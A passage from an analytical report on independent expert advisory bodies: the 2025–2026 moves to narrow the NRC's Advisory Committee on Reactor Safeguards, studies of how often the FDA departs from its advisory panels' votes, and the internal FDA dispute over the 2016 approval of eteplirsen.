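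Few people in the industry want to abolish the committee. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Energy Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Nuclear Energy Licensing Reform* summarises a June 2026 hearing at which NEI's head, Maria Korsnick, called the ACRS "a needed body" that should focus on new and novel issues. Jeffrey Merrifield, a former NRC commissioner, said that commissioners struggling with a technical question had asked the ACRS for a second opinion and found it valuable. He also thought the committee could be more efficient without losing its independence. Merrifield was describing advice that commissioners had requested, whereas the 1956 letter was useful to the public because it contained doubts that the commissioners did not want to hear.

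### Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on reforming the NRC. Section 4(b) requires the agency to reduce the ACRS's personnel and functions to "the minimum necessary" to meet its legal obligations. The committee's reviews of permits and licences must focus on issues that are truly novel or noteworthy. The order does not define those words or specify who applies them.

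According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the law requires the committee, at a minimum, to review new reactor facilities and proposed safety standards. The committee was already following a flowchart based on this reading of the law before the NRC changed its regulations. When the NRC proposed a broad rewrite of its licensing rules in 2026, the committee wrote that it had reviewed only the "unique, novel, and noteworthy aspects" of five topics.

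Other changes at the NRC have made the order more controversial. An earlier order from February 2025 requires the White House to review significant rules from independent agencies. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that drafts now become public only after the NRC and the White House agree on them, and that the president decides if they cannot agree. The ACRS normally has to meet in public, so it may be unable to discuss a confidential draft until the text is nearly final, when its advice is less likely to change anything.

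In June 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, without giving a cause. The NRC also lost more than 10 percent of its staff in the year after Trump returned to office in January 2025. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told Congress that an Energy Department official had said the NRC would "rubber-stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense Departments had already approved. Wright said he had refused. An anonymous source told Camacho that Wright had misdescribed the conversation and the official had only proposed that the agencies carry out their safety reviews at the same time.

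Whichever account is right, these events weaken the argument that the ACRS duplicates the staff's work. A second review is wasteful if the staff are numerous, expert and free to disagree with the White House, but the committee has less to duplicate if the staff are shrinking and rely more on other departments' assessments. The administration responds that the NRC has been too slow for decades and that the administration's reforms will bring more nuclear power without lowering safety.

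### The rule of November 2026

On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule that would put the order into its regulations. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes the main changes:

- The Commission would no longer have to refer applications to renew a reactor's licence to the ACRS.
- The committee would lose its authority to recommend that the Commission start writing a new rule and to receive a response within 90 days.
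- Its reviews of the NRC's safety research, which it carries out every three years, would end.
- Offsite emergency planning, threat assessment and physical security would be outside its reviews, because the NRC considers them unrelated or only marginally related to a facility's safety.
- The committee would have a minimum of seven members. The law sets a maximum of 15 and no minimum.

The Commission could still ask the ACRS for any particular review or study. The rule also deletes the wording on referring amendments to permits and licences.

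The NRC regards the rule as uncontroversial, so it published it as a direct final rule, which skips the usual proposal stage. The rule is due to take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by 17 December 2026. Comments will also count towards a companion proposed rule that the NRC published at the same time.

Some of the changes are easy to defend. The NRC has renewed many licences, and the ACRS had already decided that these applications needed less attention. After reviewing eight of them, it dropped the subcommittee meeting and shortened the full committee meeting, cutting the time it spent with applicants and staff by two-thirds. Bowen and colleagues also suggest that the NRC reconsider whether the committee needs to review renewals.

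Ending the 90-day reply is more significant. Licence reviews let the ACRS comment on what companies propose, but the power to recommend rules let it raise dangers that no company or commissioner had asked about. The Commission could reject a recommendation but had to respond within 90 days. The rule removes this limited duty to explain.

The exclusion of emergency planning is surprising because the ACRS itself pointed out in 1966 how little attention the subject was getting. The NRC could reply that it has had emergency regulations and staff to enforce them for decades, so a committee of reactor specialists has less to contribute. That is probably true of existing plants, but it is less clear for new designs whose owners may want to build close to towns, because how much emergency planning a site needs depends partly on how the reactor can fail.

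A minimum of seven members would not immediately shrink the committee, which has had nine over the past year. It had 14 in 2014 and 2017, ten in 2020 and 12 in 2023. Bowen and colleagues warn that cutting the membership too far would leave gaps in its expertise. With seven members, one vacancy might leave the committee without an expert in a subject such as metal cracking or digital controls.

The NRC estimates that the rule would save about $354,000 to $390,000 a year, depending on how it discounts future savings. The ACRS cost $5.4 million to run in fiscal 2023. Because the savings are small, the case for the rule depends mostly on whether it speeds up licensing and makes better use of the members' time.

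Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), a copy of the agency's announcement, quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh as saying the rule "focuses that expertise where it matters most". ACRS chairman Greg Halnon also supported the rule, saying it reflected the committee's mission of advising on new technologies. His support is some evidence that the members can still do their main job, although the commissioners who issued the rule also appoint them.

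### H.R. 9613

Congress still requires the ACRS to report on every application for a reactor construction permit or operating licence, and the NRC cannot end those reviews. In the week of 9 November 2026, the House passed a bill that would change this requirement, H.R. 9613, the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act. The Senate has yet to act on it.

The version that Harshbarger introduced in July would have gone much further than the NRC's rule. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026), the ACRS would review a licence application only "if the Commission specifically requests". The same condition would apply to its advice on existing reactors and on safety standards. Members could propose a review but not begin one until the Commission asked for it. For example, the committee would have needed a request from the commissioners to monitor Palisades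 after its restart, as it had promised to do. Any licence reports the Commission did request would still have been public.

The July text also had the Commission choose the committee's chair and limited members to two four-year terms unless the Commission found a compelling need to keep someone longer. A member who wanted a third term would have needed approval from the officials whose decisions the committee reviews.

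The subcommittee advanced the bill by voice vote, but it caused the most substantive disagreement of the session, according to the Office of Rep. Scott Peters' *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing*. Democrats tied their support for the six bills to the NRC's independence.

The July text required the ACRS to carry out any review the Commission requested, but the bill the House passed appears to let it decline some. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills* says the bill gives the ACRS "new flexibility to decline" to review issues that do not merit its attention. It also says the bill directs the ACRS towards safety-significant issues that relate directly to reactor design, are noteworthy or novel, and have not already come before it.

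The changed description suggests that the House gave the committee some of the Commission's choice over reviews. But a press summary is a weaker guide than the text of a law. If the Commission still has to request each review, the ACRS could decline reviews it considered pointless but could not start a review of a reactor that worried it.

The executive order directs the NRC to keep the committee's functions to the legal minimum, which is currently quite high. Bowen and colleagues point out that this minimum could fall close to zero if Congress removed the committee's duty to review applications without letting the ACRS choose which ones to review.

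### Who decides what the committee reviews

Congress considered the same choice 50 years ago, when applications were arriving faster than the ACRS could comfortably handle. In 1974 the AEC proposed ending the automatic reviews and letting its commissioners decide which applications went to the committee. A year later the new NRC sent Congress a bill that would also have ended the automatic reviews but let the ACRS choose which applications to review. Neither proposal became law.

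Bowen and colleagues recommend something close to the 1975 bill. Congress would steer the ACRS towards new issues and let it decline reviews, with the final say on which reactors it examined. They argue that commissioners have narrower technical knowledge than the committee and would rely on the staff's advice about which applications needed the committee's review, while the staff might prefer that nobody checked their work. They also think that leaving the choice to the Commission is especially risky while the White House has so much influence over it.

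There are good reasons to let the commissioners decide. They are responsible for the agency's budget and deadlines, and they answer to Congress if licensing is too slow. A committee that sets its own workload has little incentive to reduce it. The ACRS's record is reassuring, because it cut back its reviews of licence renewals without being ordered to, and it reported on Hermes 2 in less than half the time it took for Hermes. But the industry and Congress were pressing for faster licensing at the time, so the committee might be less restrained if that pressure eased.

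Still, when the ACRS reviews too much, companies lose some weeks and some money and everyone can see the delay, but when the Commission refers too little, no one hears the objections the committee would have raised. The ACRS's influence has come from examining each application and publishing what it found. A Commission that controlled the list of reviews would seldom need to override the committee, because it could leave out the applications on which it expected an unwelcome answer.

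Even the Columbia proposal would leave the committee dependent on the NRC in other ways. The commissioners would still appoint its members. Because the Federal Advisory Committee Act governs the ACRS, a federal officer would still approve its meeting agendas. Under the proposal, ACRS members and NRC staff would meet early in each application to discuss whether a review would be worthwhile, and the committee would make the final decision.

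## How often the FDA departs from its panels

The FDA disagrees with its panels more often than the NRC does with the ACRS, where open conflicts are rare. Because FDA panels usually vote, researchers can compare hundreds of recommendations with the agency's later decisions. In the main studies of votes since 2008, the FDA followed 78 to 88 percent of recommendations, depending on the period and on how long the researchers waited for it to act. In most of the departures within a year of a vote, the FDA was more restrictive than its panel.

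### Inside a panel meeting

The FDA's cancer drugs panel met on 30 April 2026 to consider camizestrant, AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug. Two days earlier, FDA (2026) posted a briefing document that combined material from the agency and the company. At such meetings, the company and the FDA's reviewers present their evidence and answer questions, members of the public speak, and the panel votes on the agency's questions. The morning session lasted just under four hours, according to the transcript, FDA's *Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee (ODAC) Meeting* (2026). Panel members therefore have far less time with the evidence than the staff who review the application.

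Temporary members usually make up about half of a panel's voters. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers 88 meetings on drugs, with a median of 15 members taking part. The FDA went against the temporary members' recommendation in 11 meetings, and in nine of those the temporary members had favoured approving the drug or keeping it on the market. It went against the permanent members' recommendation in 17 meetings, and in 10 of those the permanent members had favoured the drug. These numbers are small, and temporary members may simply know the disease better and see more value in another treatment.

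Public testimony may affect the vote too. Diana Zuckerman, president of the nonprofit National Center for Health Research, writes in *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees* that numerous panel members have told her they voted for products of questionable efficacy because they did not want to seem indifferent to patients. If this is common, some favourable votes overstate members' confidence in the evidence, and an official who refuses a drug may be closer to their scientific opinion than the vote suggests.

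### Votes from 2008 to 2015

In the *Milbank Quarterly*, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared 376 panel votes from 2008 to 2015 with the FDA's final actions. They chose one voting question from each meeting, took the majority's answer as the panel's advice, and checked what the FDA had done a year later. According to Brennan's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (2019), 271 of the meetings considered a new product, 78 a new use for an existing product, and 27 a safety action, such as a stronger warning or a withdrawal.

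The FDA departed from its panels' advice in 83 of 376 meetings, or 22 percent. About three quarters of these decisions were more restrictive than the advice (62, or 16.5 percent of all meetings), and the rest were more permissive (21, or 5.6 percent).

Of the 21 cases in which the FDA was more permissive than its panel, only nine were approvals of a new product or use. They made up 2.6 percent of the 349 meetings on such approvals. In the other 12 cases, the panel had wanted a safety action that the FDA did not take within a year.

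Much of the three-to-one ratio of stricter to more lenient departures comes from how the panels voted. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reports that the agency was more restrictive than the panel after 23 percent of favourable votes and less restrictive after 19 percent of unfavourable ones. The rates are similar, but they imply about 270 favourable votes and 110 unfavourable ones, so the FDA had far more chances to be stricter than its panels than to be more lenient.

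Many of the refusals were temporary. Of the 62 restrictive decisions, 48 concerned new products, and the FDA later approved 29 of those. Restrictive decisions also became less common during the period. Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds* notes that almost half came in 2008 and 2009 and fewer than a tenth in the last two years.

The FDA was more likely to depart from a panel whose members disagreed, which makes sense because a 7–6 vote gives an official much less guidance than a 13–0 vote. Joseph Ross, one of the researchers, told MedCity News that disagreement within the panel was the only factor that predicted a departure, but safety was also a factor in the published results. The FDA departed from 13 of the 27 votes on safety actions (48 percent), compared with 20 percent of the votes on approvals.

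The study found no measurable effect from what public speakers said, members' conflicts of interest, press coverage in the six months before the meeting, or whether the product met an unmet need. BioWorld (2019) reports that a 2007 law had limited how many members could have conflicts, which may explain why conflicts had no visible effect. An average over 376 meetings could easily miss a few in which public pressure was decisive. The best-known possible example, the FDA's 2016 approval of the muscular dystrophy drug eteplirsen against its panel's vote, came after the study period.

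The researchers thought the FDA was stricter than its panels on approvals partly because it can ask a company for another study and wait, while panel members have to vote on the evidence they have that day. On safety, Zhang suggested that the agency was protecting its credibility by avoiding new actions of any kind. That would explain why the FDA was slower than its panels both to approve drugs and to restrict them.

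The 2019 approval of Xpovio, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, shows how hard it can be to judge an approval that goes against a panel's advice. The panel voted 8–5 to wait for the results of a larger trial. The FDA granted accelerated approval anyway, using the earlier trial and confidential early data from the larger trial's independent monitoring board. Having evidence that the panel did not have is a good reason to depart from its vote, but outsiders could not check that evidence, and one panel member said the FDA should have waited until it was public. Critics also pointed to a high rate of fatal side effects, 8.9 percent in the trial.

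### Votes from 2010 to 2021

A later study seems to contradict the Milbank findings. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings of the FDA's drug panels from 2010 to 2021. Of the 298 meetings where they could compare the vote with the outcome, the agency had followed the vote in 262, or 88 percent, by November 2022. When it disagreed, it was more likely to approve a drug after a negative vote than to refuse one after a positive vote.

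The two studies are compatible, because they waited for different lengths of time. Daval and colleagues also counted the outcomes of votes on new drugs after one year, and that count looks much like the Milbank one:

| Votes and cut-off | FDA more restrictive after a favourable vote | FDA less restrictive after an unfavourable vote |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all votes, after one year | 62 of about 270 (23%) | 21 of about 110 (19%) |
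| Daval and colleagues, new drugs, after one year | 22 of 149 (15%) | 8 of 66 (12%) |
| Daval and colleagues, new drugs, by November 2022 | 5 of 147 (3%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

(The last row leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced.)

After one year, the FDA had held back 22 drugs that a panel supported and approved eight that a panel opposed, a ratio of nearly three to one, as in the Milbank study. By November 2022, it had approved most of the 22, and the number approved against a panel's advice had risen from eight to 20. A company can submit more evidence after a refusal, and the FDA seldom withdraws a drug. So the longer researchers wait, the fewer restrictive departures and the more permissive ones they will count, even if the FDA's standards stay the same.

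Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. Nearly two years is long enough for a company to finish another trial, so Daval and colleagues warn that the FDA was not overruling the panel in many of the later approvals. The one-year figure is probably a better count of overrides, though it can include approvals like Xpovio's that relied on data the panel had not seen.

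The FDA can ask a panel to vote again on the same drug, but it rarely does. Daval and colleagues found eight such votes. In six cases, a negative first vote was followed by a positive one, and the FDA approved all eight drugs. This suggests that panels will change their minds when the evidence improves, although the agency may have asked for second votes mainly when it expected a positive result.

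Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher at the University of Southern California, was more critical in a commentary on the study. *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023) quotes her as saying that the agency seems to have been "looking for reasons to approve drugs". She thought this would be acceptable if it reflected the public's wish for faster access, but deeply concerning if it reflected the industry's influence. The long-term counts fit her reading, but they would look much the same if companies were answering the panels' objections.

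Another count supports the one-year pattern. 3D Communications, a firm that helps companies prepare for panel meetings, compared votes with the FDA's first decision after 133 meetings from 2017 through 2022. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports that the agency rejected 12 products after a positive vote and approved six after a negative one. Those six permissive overrides were about 4.5 percent of the meetings.

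Studies can differ on whether a particular approval went against a panel's advice. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) describes an earlier study by Daval and others in the journal *Health Affairs*, which found that the FDA approved ten new drugs from 2010 to 2021 despite a negative vote. These included eteplirsen, Xpovio, the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, and flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women. But in the 2023 study, flibanserin is one of the six drugs whose panels first voted no and then voted yes, so approving it followed the most recent advice.

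### Which drugs go to a panel

These rates all leave out the drugs that the FDA never sends to a panel, and that group has grown. *Outrage of the Month*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, uses figures from the Health Affairs study to show that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a panel fell from 59 percent in 2011 to 8 percent in 2020 and 6 percent in 2021. The foundation Arnold Ventures reports 11 out of 55 for 2023, or 20 percent, a partial recovery.

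Daval and colleagues found a similar fall in drug panel meetings, from 50 in 2012 to 18 in both 2020 and 2021. They suggest several reasons: meetings are expensive to prepare, the FDA may be relying more on its own reviewers, and the pandemic disrupted its work. The pandemic is a weak explanation, since the agency held meetings online.

The FDA's choice of which drugs to send to a panel can raise or lower the agreement rate even if its decisions stay the same. Suppose it decides on 50 drugs a year, 30 easy and 20 hard, and a panel would agree with it on every easy drug and on 14 of the hard ones. The agreement rate is 88 percent if all 50 go to a panel and 70 percent if only the hard ones do. If the agency can predict which decisions a panel will agree with and sends only those drugs, the rate is 100 percent.

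A steady agreement rate does not show that panels have kept their influence. Daval and colleagues found that the rate changed little while the number of meetings fell by more than half. Panels and the FDA may agree because the panels persuaded the agency, because they predicted what it would do anyway, or because the FDA arranged meetings to favour the decision it wanted. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, reviewed 15 studies and found that the most consistent result was close agreement between panels and the FDA, which any of these three explanations would predict.

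Public Citizen says the FDA must by law summarize its reasons in writing when it approves a new drug without sending it to a panel. A paper in Health Affairs found that the reasons the agency gives are broad, and recommended that it publish criteria for choosing which drugs to refer. Outsiders could then check a decision to skip the panel against criteria set in advance.

### Departures in 2025 and 2026

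In 2025 the FDA departed from its panels in three of seven decisions, or 43 percent, compared with 16 percent from 2020 to 2024, according to analysts at the investment bank Jefferies cited in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The agency approved UroGen Pharma's Zusduri and GSK's Blenrep after negative votes and rejected Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one.

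Seven decisions are too few to show that the FDA had changed its approach. If the true rate were still 16 percent, three or more departures in seven would happen about 9 percent of the time. The fall in meetings is better evidence of a change. Jefferies counted an average of 12 meetings a year from 2021 to 2024 and no new ones after August 2025. Its totals are lower than those of Daval and colleagues for the same years, so it evidently counted a narrower set.

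In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to stop holding panels on individual drugs. He told KFF Health News that they were "redundant" because the agency had begun publishing the letters in which it refuses a drug. These letters give the FDA's reasons, but the agency writes them itself after deciding. They also cover only refusals, so they would contain no information about an approval that most panel members opposed. Tidmarsh later seemed to soften this position, and he left the agency in November.

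The FDA continued to hold panel meetings. In June 2026, outside experts unanimously backed Moderna's flu vaccine, which the agency had declined to review earlier in the year (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In July, panels voted on Capricor's deramiocel, a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and on the melanoma treatment Tudriqev.

The clearest departure of 2026 was the FDA's approval of camizestrant, which its panel had voted against 6–3. The FDA's documents date the panel's meeting to 30 April, though some press reports place the vote in May. The ASCO Post's *FDA Approves Camizestrant Combination Regimen for Locally Advanced or Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2026) reports that the drug received accelerated approval on 4 September.

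The FDA had new information by then, because after the meeting it had asked AstraZeneca for more analyses of tumour DNA in patients' blood and extended its review. Fierce Pharma's *FDA approves AstraZeneca’s Etcamah, opening ctDNA-guided treatment paradigm in breast cancer* reports that after eight weeks, levels of this DNA fell by 99 percent in patients who switched to camizestrant and rose by 64 percent in those who did not.

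Those results strengthen the evidence that the drug acts on the cancer, but they do less to answer the panel's objection to the early switch. Only 14 percent of patients in the comparison group later received a drug of the same type, so the trial could not show whether switching early is better than waiting. One member who voted no said he would have voted yes if the drug had extended patients' lives, and the survival data were still immature when the FDA approved it. The panel might have found the new analyses persuasive, but the agency approved the drug without asking the panel to vote again.

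Two other decisions from 2026 would count as agreement in a tally, although neither was simple. The panel and a senior official disagreed with the FDA's own reviewers about Tudriqev. The panel voted 9–3 against deramiocel on 29 July, and the FDA rejected it on 20 November. According to BioSpace's *Capricor’s regulatory odyssey for DMD cell therapy hits second FDA rejection*, the panel had mainly discussed the therapy's effect on the heart. Capricor then asked for approval based on arm function instead, which members had discussed more favourably.

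BioSpace's *Capricor CEO says FDA never gave DMD cell therapy a ‘fair shake’* reports that the FDA publicly gave different reasons for the refusal, citing unauthorised changes to the trial's statistical plan and problems with blinding, the practice of hiding who received the treatment. Capricor disputes this and says an audit it commissioned found that nobody had tampered with the data. Either way, the refusal agreed with the panel's vote but did not depend on it.

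A panel can also be less cautious than the FDA's staff. On 23 July 2026, a committee on compounding pharmacies, which make drugs to order, considered whether those pharmacies could dispense several peptides. *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides* (Semuels, 2026) reports that the committee backed one of them, BPC-157, by eight votes to six with one abstention. FDA staff had found only one trial of the peptide's effectiveness for the bowel disease in question. The trial had 46 participants and used an enema rather than an injection.

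Supporters argued that patients were already buying peptides from unregulated sellers, so pharmacies would be safer. That is a reasonable argument about harm, but it is not evidence that the peptide works. Many of the voting members worked for or advised companies that could profit from a yes vote, and most of the yes votes came from members with ties to telehealth companies. The vote did not bind the FDA, which would still have to complete a lengthy public rulemaking. Daval and colleagues left votes like this out of their agreement rate, so a study using the same method would not record what the FDA eventually does.

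The rules still leave the FDA most of the choice over whether to call a panel, and the people making that choice keep changing. Kyle Diamantas was acting commissioner when the agency approved camizestrant. In *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, Gardner (2026) reported on 1 December that Sara Brenner would take over, also as acting commissioner, and that some analysts doubted the agency would have a permanent head during the rest of President Trump's term.

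### Whether panels should keep voting

When he was commissioner, Califf had doubts about voting because he was concerned that people treat the total as a verdict. The agency has long said that it pays more attention to members' reasons than to the count. This position has some merit. Zhang acknowledged that reducing a meeting to one yes-or-no question leaves out the hesitation members express along with their votes. Public Citizen adds that the wording of the FDA's questions has varied widely, and that some questions did not ask whether to approve the drug.

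But most of these problems come from the questions, which the FDA could improve without ending the vote. In the 3D Communications survey of more than 400 current and former panel members, 95 percent said panels should keep voting on products' benefits and risks. Public interest groups and industry representatives also defended voting at an FDA listening session in June 2024, according to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committees*. These groups seldom agree about the FDA, so their agreement is some evidence for keeping the vote.

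A majority in the 3D Communications survey wanted a threshold at which a negative vote would block approval. The panels the FDA departs from are mostly divided, so a high threshold would have stopped few approvals. A two-thirds threshold would have blocked camizestrant, whose 6–3 vote met it exactly, but not Xpovio, at 8–5. Members might also vote differently if they knew that a negative vote could block a drug.

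### Explaining a departure

The FDA must give reasons for not consulting a panel on a new drug, but it has no matching duty to publish a reply when it overrules one. Craven reports that the agency does not typically elaborate on why it disagreed with a negative vote. The Health Affairs study names one exception, aducanumab, for which the FDA's published review included a section responding to the panel's concerns. The study proposes such responses as a model for other drugs and compares them to agencies' replies to public comments during rulemaking.

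Speakers at the 2024 listening session similarly proposed that the FDA publish a summary straight after each meeting and explain any later decision that differed from the panel's advice. These steps would not force the agency to change a decision, and for most drugs they would add little work, because the FDA follows most votes and its reviewers have to work through the evidence anyway.

Explaining a departure is harder in cases like Xpovio, where part of the reason is confidential trial data. The FDA could still say that such data existed and which of the panel's objections they addressed, then publish the details once the trial ended. This would also help researchers separate approvals based on new evidence from those in which officials judged the same evidence differently, which they cannot do from the existing counts.

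A duty to explain could also make the FDA less willing to consult panels, because it could avoid writing a reply by not asking for a vote. The proposal would work better alongside published criteria for referring drugs to panels, which would make meetings harder to skip.

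## Eteplirsen, approved in 2016 against panel and reviewers

In September 2016 the FDA granted accelerated approval to eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. A panel had narrowly voted against it in April, and the agency's own reviewers had unanimously recommended refusal. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, overruled both. The FDA rarely explains why it departs from a panel, but this time it published the memos in which its senior officials argued about the decision. They included memos by Woodcock and her main opponent, Ellis Unger, who ran the office that would normally have decided. The FDA released them with *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (2016), in which Borio, the agency's acting chief scientist, set out the history after she and a review board had interviewed both sides.

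### The disease and the drug

Duchenne muscular dystrophy comes from mutations in the gene for dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from the strain of contracting. Almost all patients are boys. They lose the ability to walk in childhood or adolescence and die of heart or breathing failure between their teens and their thirties. Steroids delay the decline, but in 2016 no approved drug treated the cause.

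Cells build dystrophin from a copied genetic message made up of sections called exons. In many Duchenne patients, missing exons cause the cell to misread the rest of the message, and it makes almost no dystrophin. Eteplirsen makes the cell skip exon 51, which can correct the reading and allow the cell to make a shortened dystrophin. People with Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease, have a similar shortened protein. The drug suits about 13 percent of Duchenne patients, a group Woodcock estimated at 600 to 1,300 people in the United States.

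### Twelve boys

Sarepta Therapeutics, the drug's maker, based its application on a trial of 12 boys. Four received 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight each week, four received 50, and four received a placebo. At 24 weeks the drug had shown no effect on the main measure, the distance a boy could walk in six minutes. The placebo group then switched to eteplirsen, so the trial no longer had an untreated group.

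Sarepta kept treating the boys for more than three years and compared them with 13 untreated boys from historical records, according to BioCentury's *FDA panel doubts Sarepta has shown eteplirsen's efficacy* (2016). An FDA official told the panel that the agency accepts such comparisons for some rare, fatal diseases with a predictable course, according to RAPS (2016), a news report from a society of regulatory professionals. But Duchenne progresses at different speeds in different boys, and hope can make a boy try harder on a walking test. Unger compared the case to a laser treatment for heart disease in the 1990s. In studies without a proper control group, patients could exercise for much longer after the treatment, but later trials with a sham operation found that it did not work. The FDA's reviewers concluded that the 12 boys had declined at about the same rate as untreated patients.

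That left dystrophin as a possible surrogate endpoint. Both sides agreed that it was suitable, since the lack of dystrophin causes the disease, but they disagreed about whether the drug produced enough. A 2013 paper had reported that eteplirsen raised the share of muscle fibres containing dystrophin to 23 percent, and Sarepta publicised the result. But that method counts a fibre as positive if it contains any dystrophin at all. When three pathologists reread the images without knowing which boys had received the drug, most of the effect disappeared.

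A Western blot, a laboratory test that measures the amount of a protein, gave a much lower figure, an average of 0.93 percent of the normal amount of dystrophin after 180 weeks. This did not show how much dystrophin the drug had added, because only three boys had usable muscle samples from before treatment. Sarepta used samples from other patients in place of the missing ones, and the earlier samples came from a different muscle than the later ones.

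### The panel's votes and the families' testimony

The panel met on 25 April 2016. It voted 7–3, with three abstentions, that the clinical results did not provide substantial evidence that eteplirsen worked, and 7–6 against accelerated approval. A blog post, *Eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy* (2016), gives 8–5 for the second vote, but Woodcock and Borio both give 7–6, and Borio cites the meeting's transcript.

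Patients had a strong presence at the meeting, and more than 50 people registered to speak. Woodcock had asked for a longer public hearing than usual. The reviewers worried that they would not have time for their own presentations and asked for a second day, but their superiors refused. The panel's consumer representative and both patient representatives were among the six members who voted for accelerated approval. According to Scrip's *Data Trumps Anecdotes, Emotion At Sarepta Panel*, the meeting ended with angry shouting from parents and advocates.

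Families know things a trial cannot measure, such as how much another six months of walking matters to a boy, or what risks he would accept for it. Congress had told the FDA in 2012 to seek patients' views, and Woodcock told the panel to take them into account when weighing benefits and risks. But the panel's vote on effectiveness depended on how the boys would have done without the drug. Parents cannot know this, which is why trials have control groups, so their testimony is weak evidence of effectiveness.

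The pressure also reached FDA staff. Unger received 2,792 emails urging approval, and some of the public's messages to the agency were abusive. Woodcock had the reviewers join her at six to 12 meetings with patient groups, often with boys who had the disease. One reviewer called the meetings "intense," "personal," and "intimidating."

It is unclear how far this affected the decision. Most of the panel voted no despite the pressure. Woodcock said she became involved partly because of public interest in the drug, and partly because she had long thought the FDA's reviewers too conservative about accelerated approval. Given that view, she might have approved eteplirsen even without the pressure. Pink Sheet's *Sarepta Complained To Woodcock About Exondys 51 Review Early And Often* describes released documents in which Sarepta officials also repeatedly begged her for approval.

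### The dispute inside the FDA

Woodcock told Borio's board that she had leaned towards approval as early as 2014 and had tried to persuade the reviewers. On 4 May 2016, nine days after the panel met, she told the reviewers that she intended to approve the drug, although she had not yet seen drafts of their final reviews.

The reviewers urged her to wait for more data. On 3 June she wrote to Sarepta asking for muscle samples from a second, larger study, taken from the same boys and the same muscle before and after treatment. If the samples showed a "meaningful increase" in dystrophin, she expected to approve the drug within four business days.

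The results came on 27 June and were disappointing. Twelve boys had usable measurements after 48 weeks of treatment. Their dystrophin had risen by an average of 0.22 to 0.32 percent of the normal amount, depending on how the company handled readings too low to measure. Only one boy gained more than 1 percent of normal. Woodcock delayed the approval, but on 14 July she signed a memo saying the drug met the standard.

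Unger had already warned Woodcock that, as far as he knew, no centre director had ever overruled both the reviewers and a panel on whether a drug worked. He appealed on 18 July. His immediate superior, John Jenkins, who ran the Office of New Drugs, agreed with him. Pink Sheet's *Woodcock's 'Bias' In Sarepta Case Made Jenkins Worry About Future Drug Reviews* reports that Jenkins told the commissioner he was concerned about leaving his office in Woodcock's hands when he retired.

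The FDA's appeal procedure was a poor fit for this dispute because it covers whether a centre followed its processes, considered the evidence and gave the dissenter a hearing, but not who is right about the science. Unger lost on those terms, and he had admitted that there was enough time for discussion. The board, which Borio chaired, advised the commissioner on 8 August not to send the case back. But it also found that Woodcock's early involvement had "upended the typical review and decision-making process" and might have discouraged staff from arguing with her. Nobody except Woodcock had formally reviewed Unger's scientific objections, and she had decided in her own favour. The board urged the commissioner to examine the science himself or convene a group of experts to do it.

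Borio added her own opinion that the data did not support accelerated approval. Unger and Borio both objected when the commissioner, Robert Califf, circulated a draft decision supporting Woodcock, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. In his final memo of 16 September, Califf deferred to Woodcock's judgement and authority. BioPharma Dive reports that he found she had not "succumbed to pressure" from patients, the press or others.

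Deferring was defensible as a general practice, because a commissioner who reopened every scientific dispute would undermine the people he had appointed to settle them. But in this case he deferred to one of the two parties to the dispute. The panel was the only outside body that had considered the science, and the FDA could have asked it to vote again after reviewing the new muscle data, which it had not seen.

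### The reasons on paper

Woodcock argued in her memo that the drug did not have to turn Duchenne into a milder disease, and that a benefit could be as small as a few more months of walking. She rejected the idea that patients need at least 10 percent of normal dystrophin, because she thought the figure came from older staining tests that overestimated dystrophin levels. She also pointed to boys with a different mutation who may naturally make traces of dystrophin and who lose the ability to walk about two years later than others. Among the treated boys who could still walk, those with more dystrophin tended to lose less function.

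Unger replied that nobody could compare these tiny amounts with published figures, because laboratories measured dystrophin in different ways. Sarepta's interim chief executive had told the panel the same thing. If the comparison was valid, eteplirsen's effect was less than a tenth of what experts thought necessary. Unger also doubted that a little dystrophin could help much, because it supports the muscle physically rather than speeding up a reaction as an enzyme does. He wrote that a rise of three parts in a thousand was like clearing 1/32 of an inch from a pavement covered in ten inches of snow.

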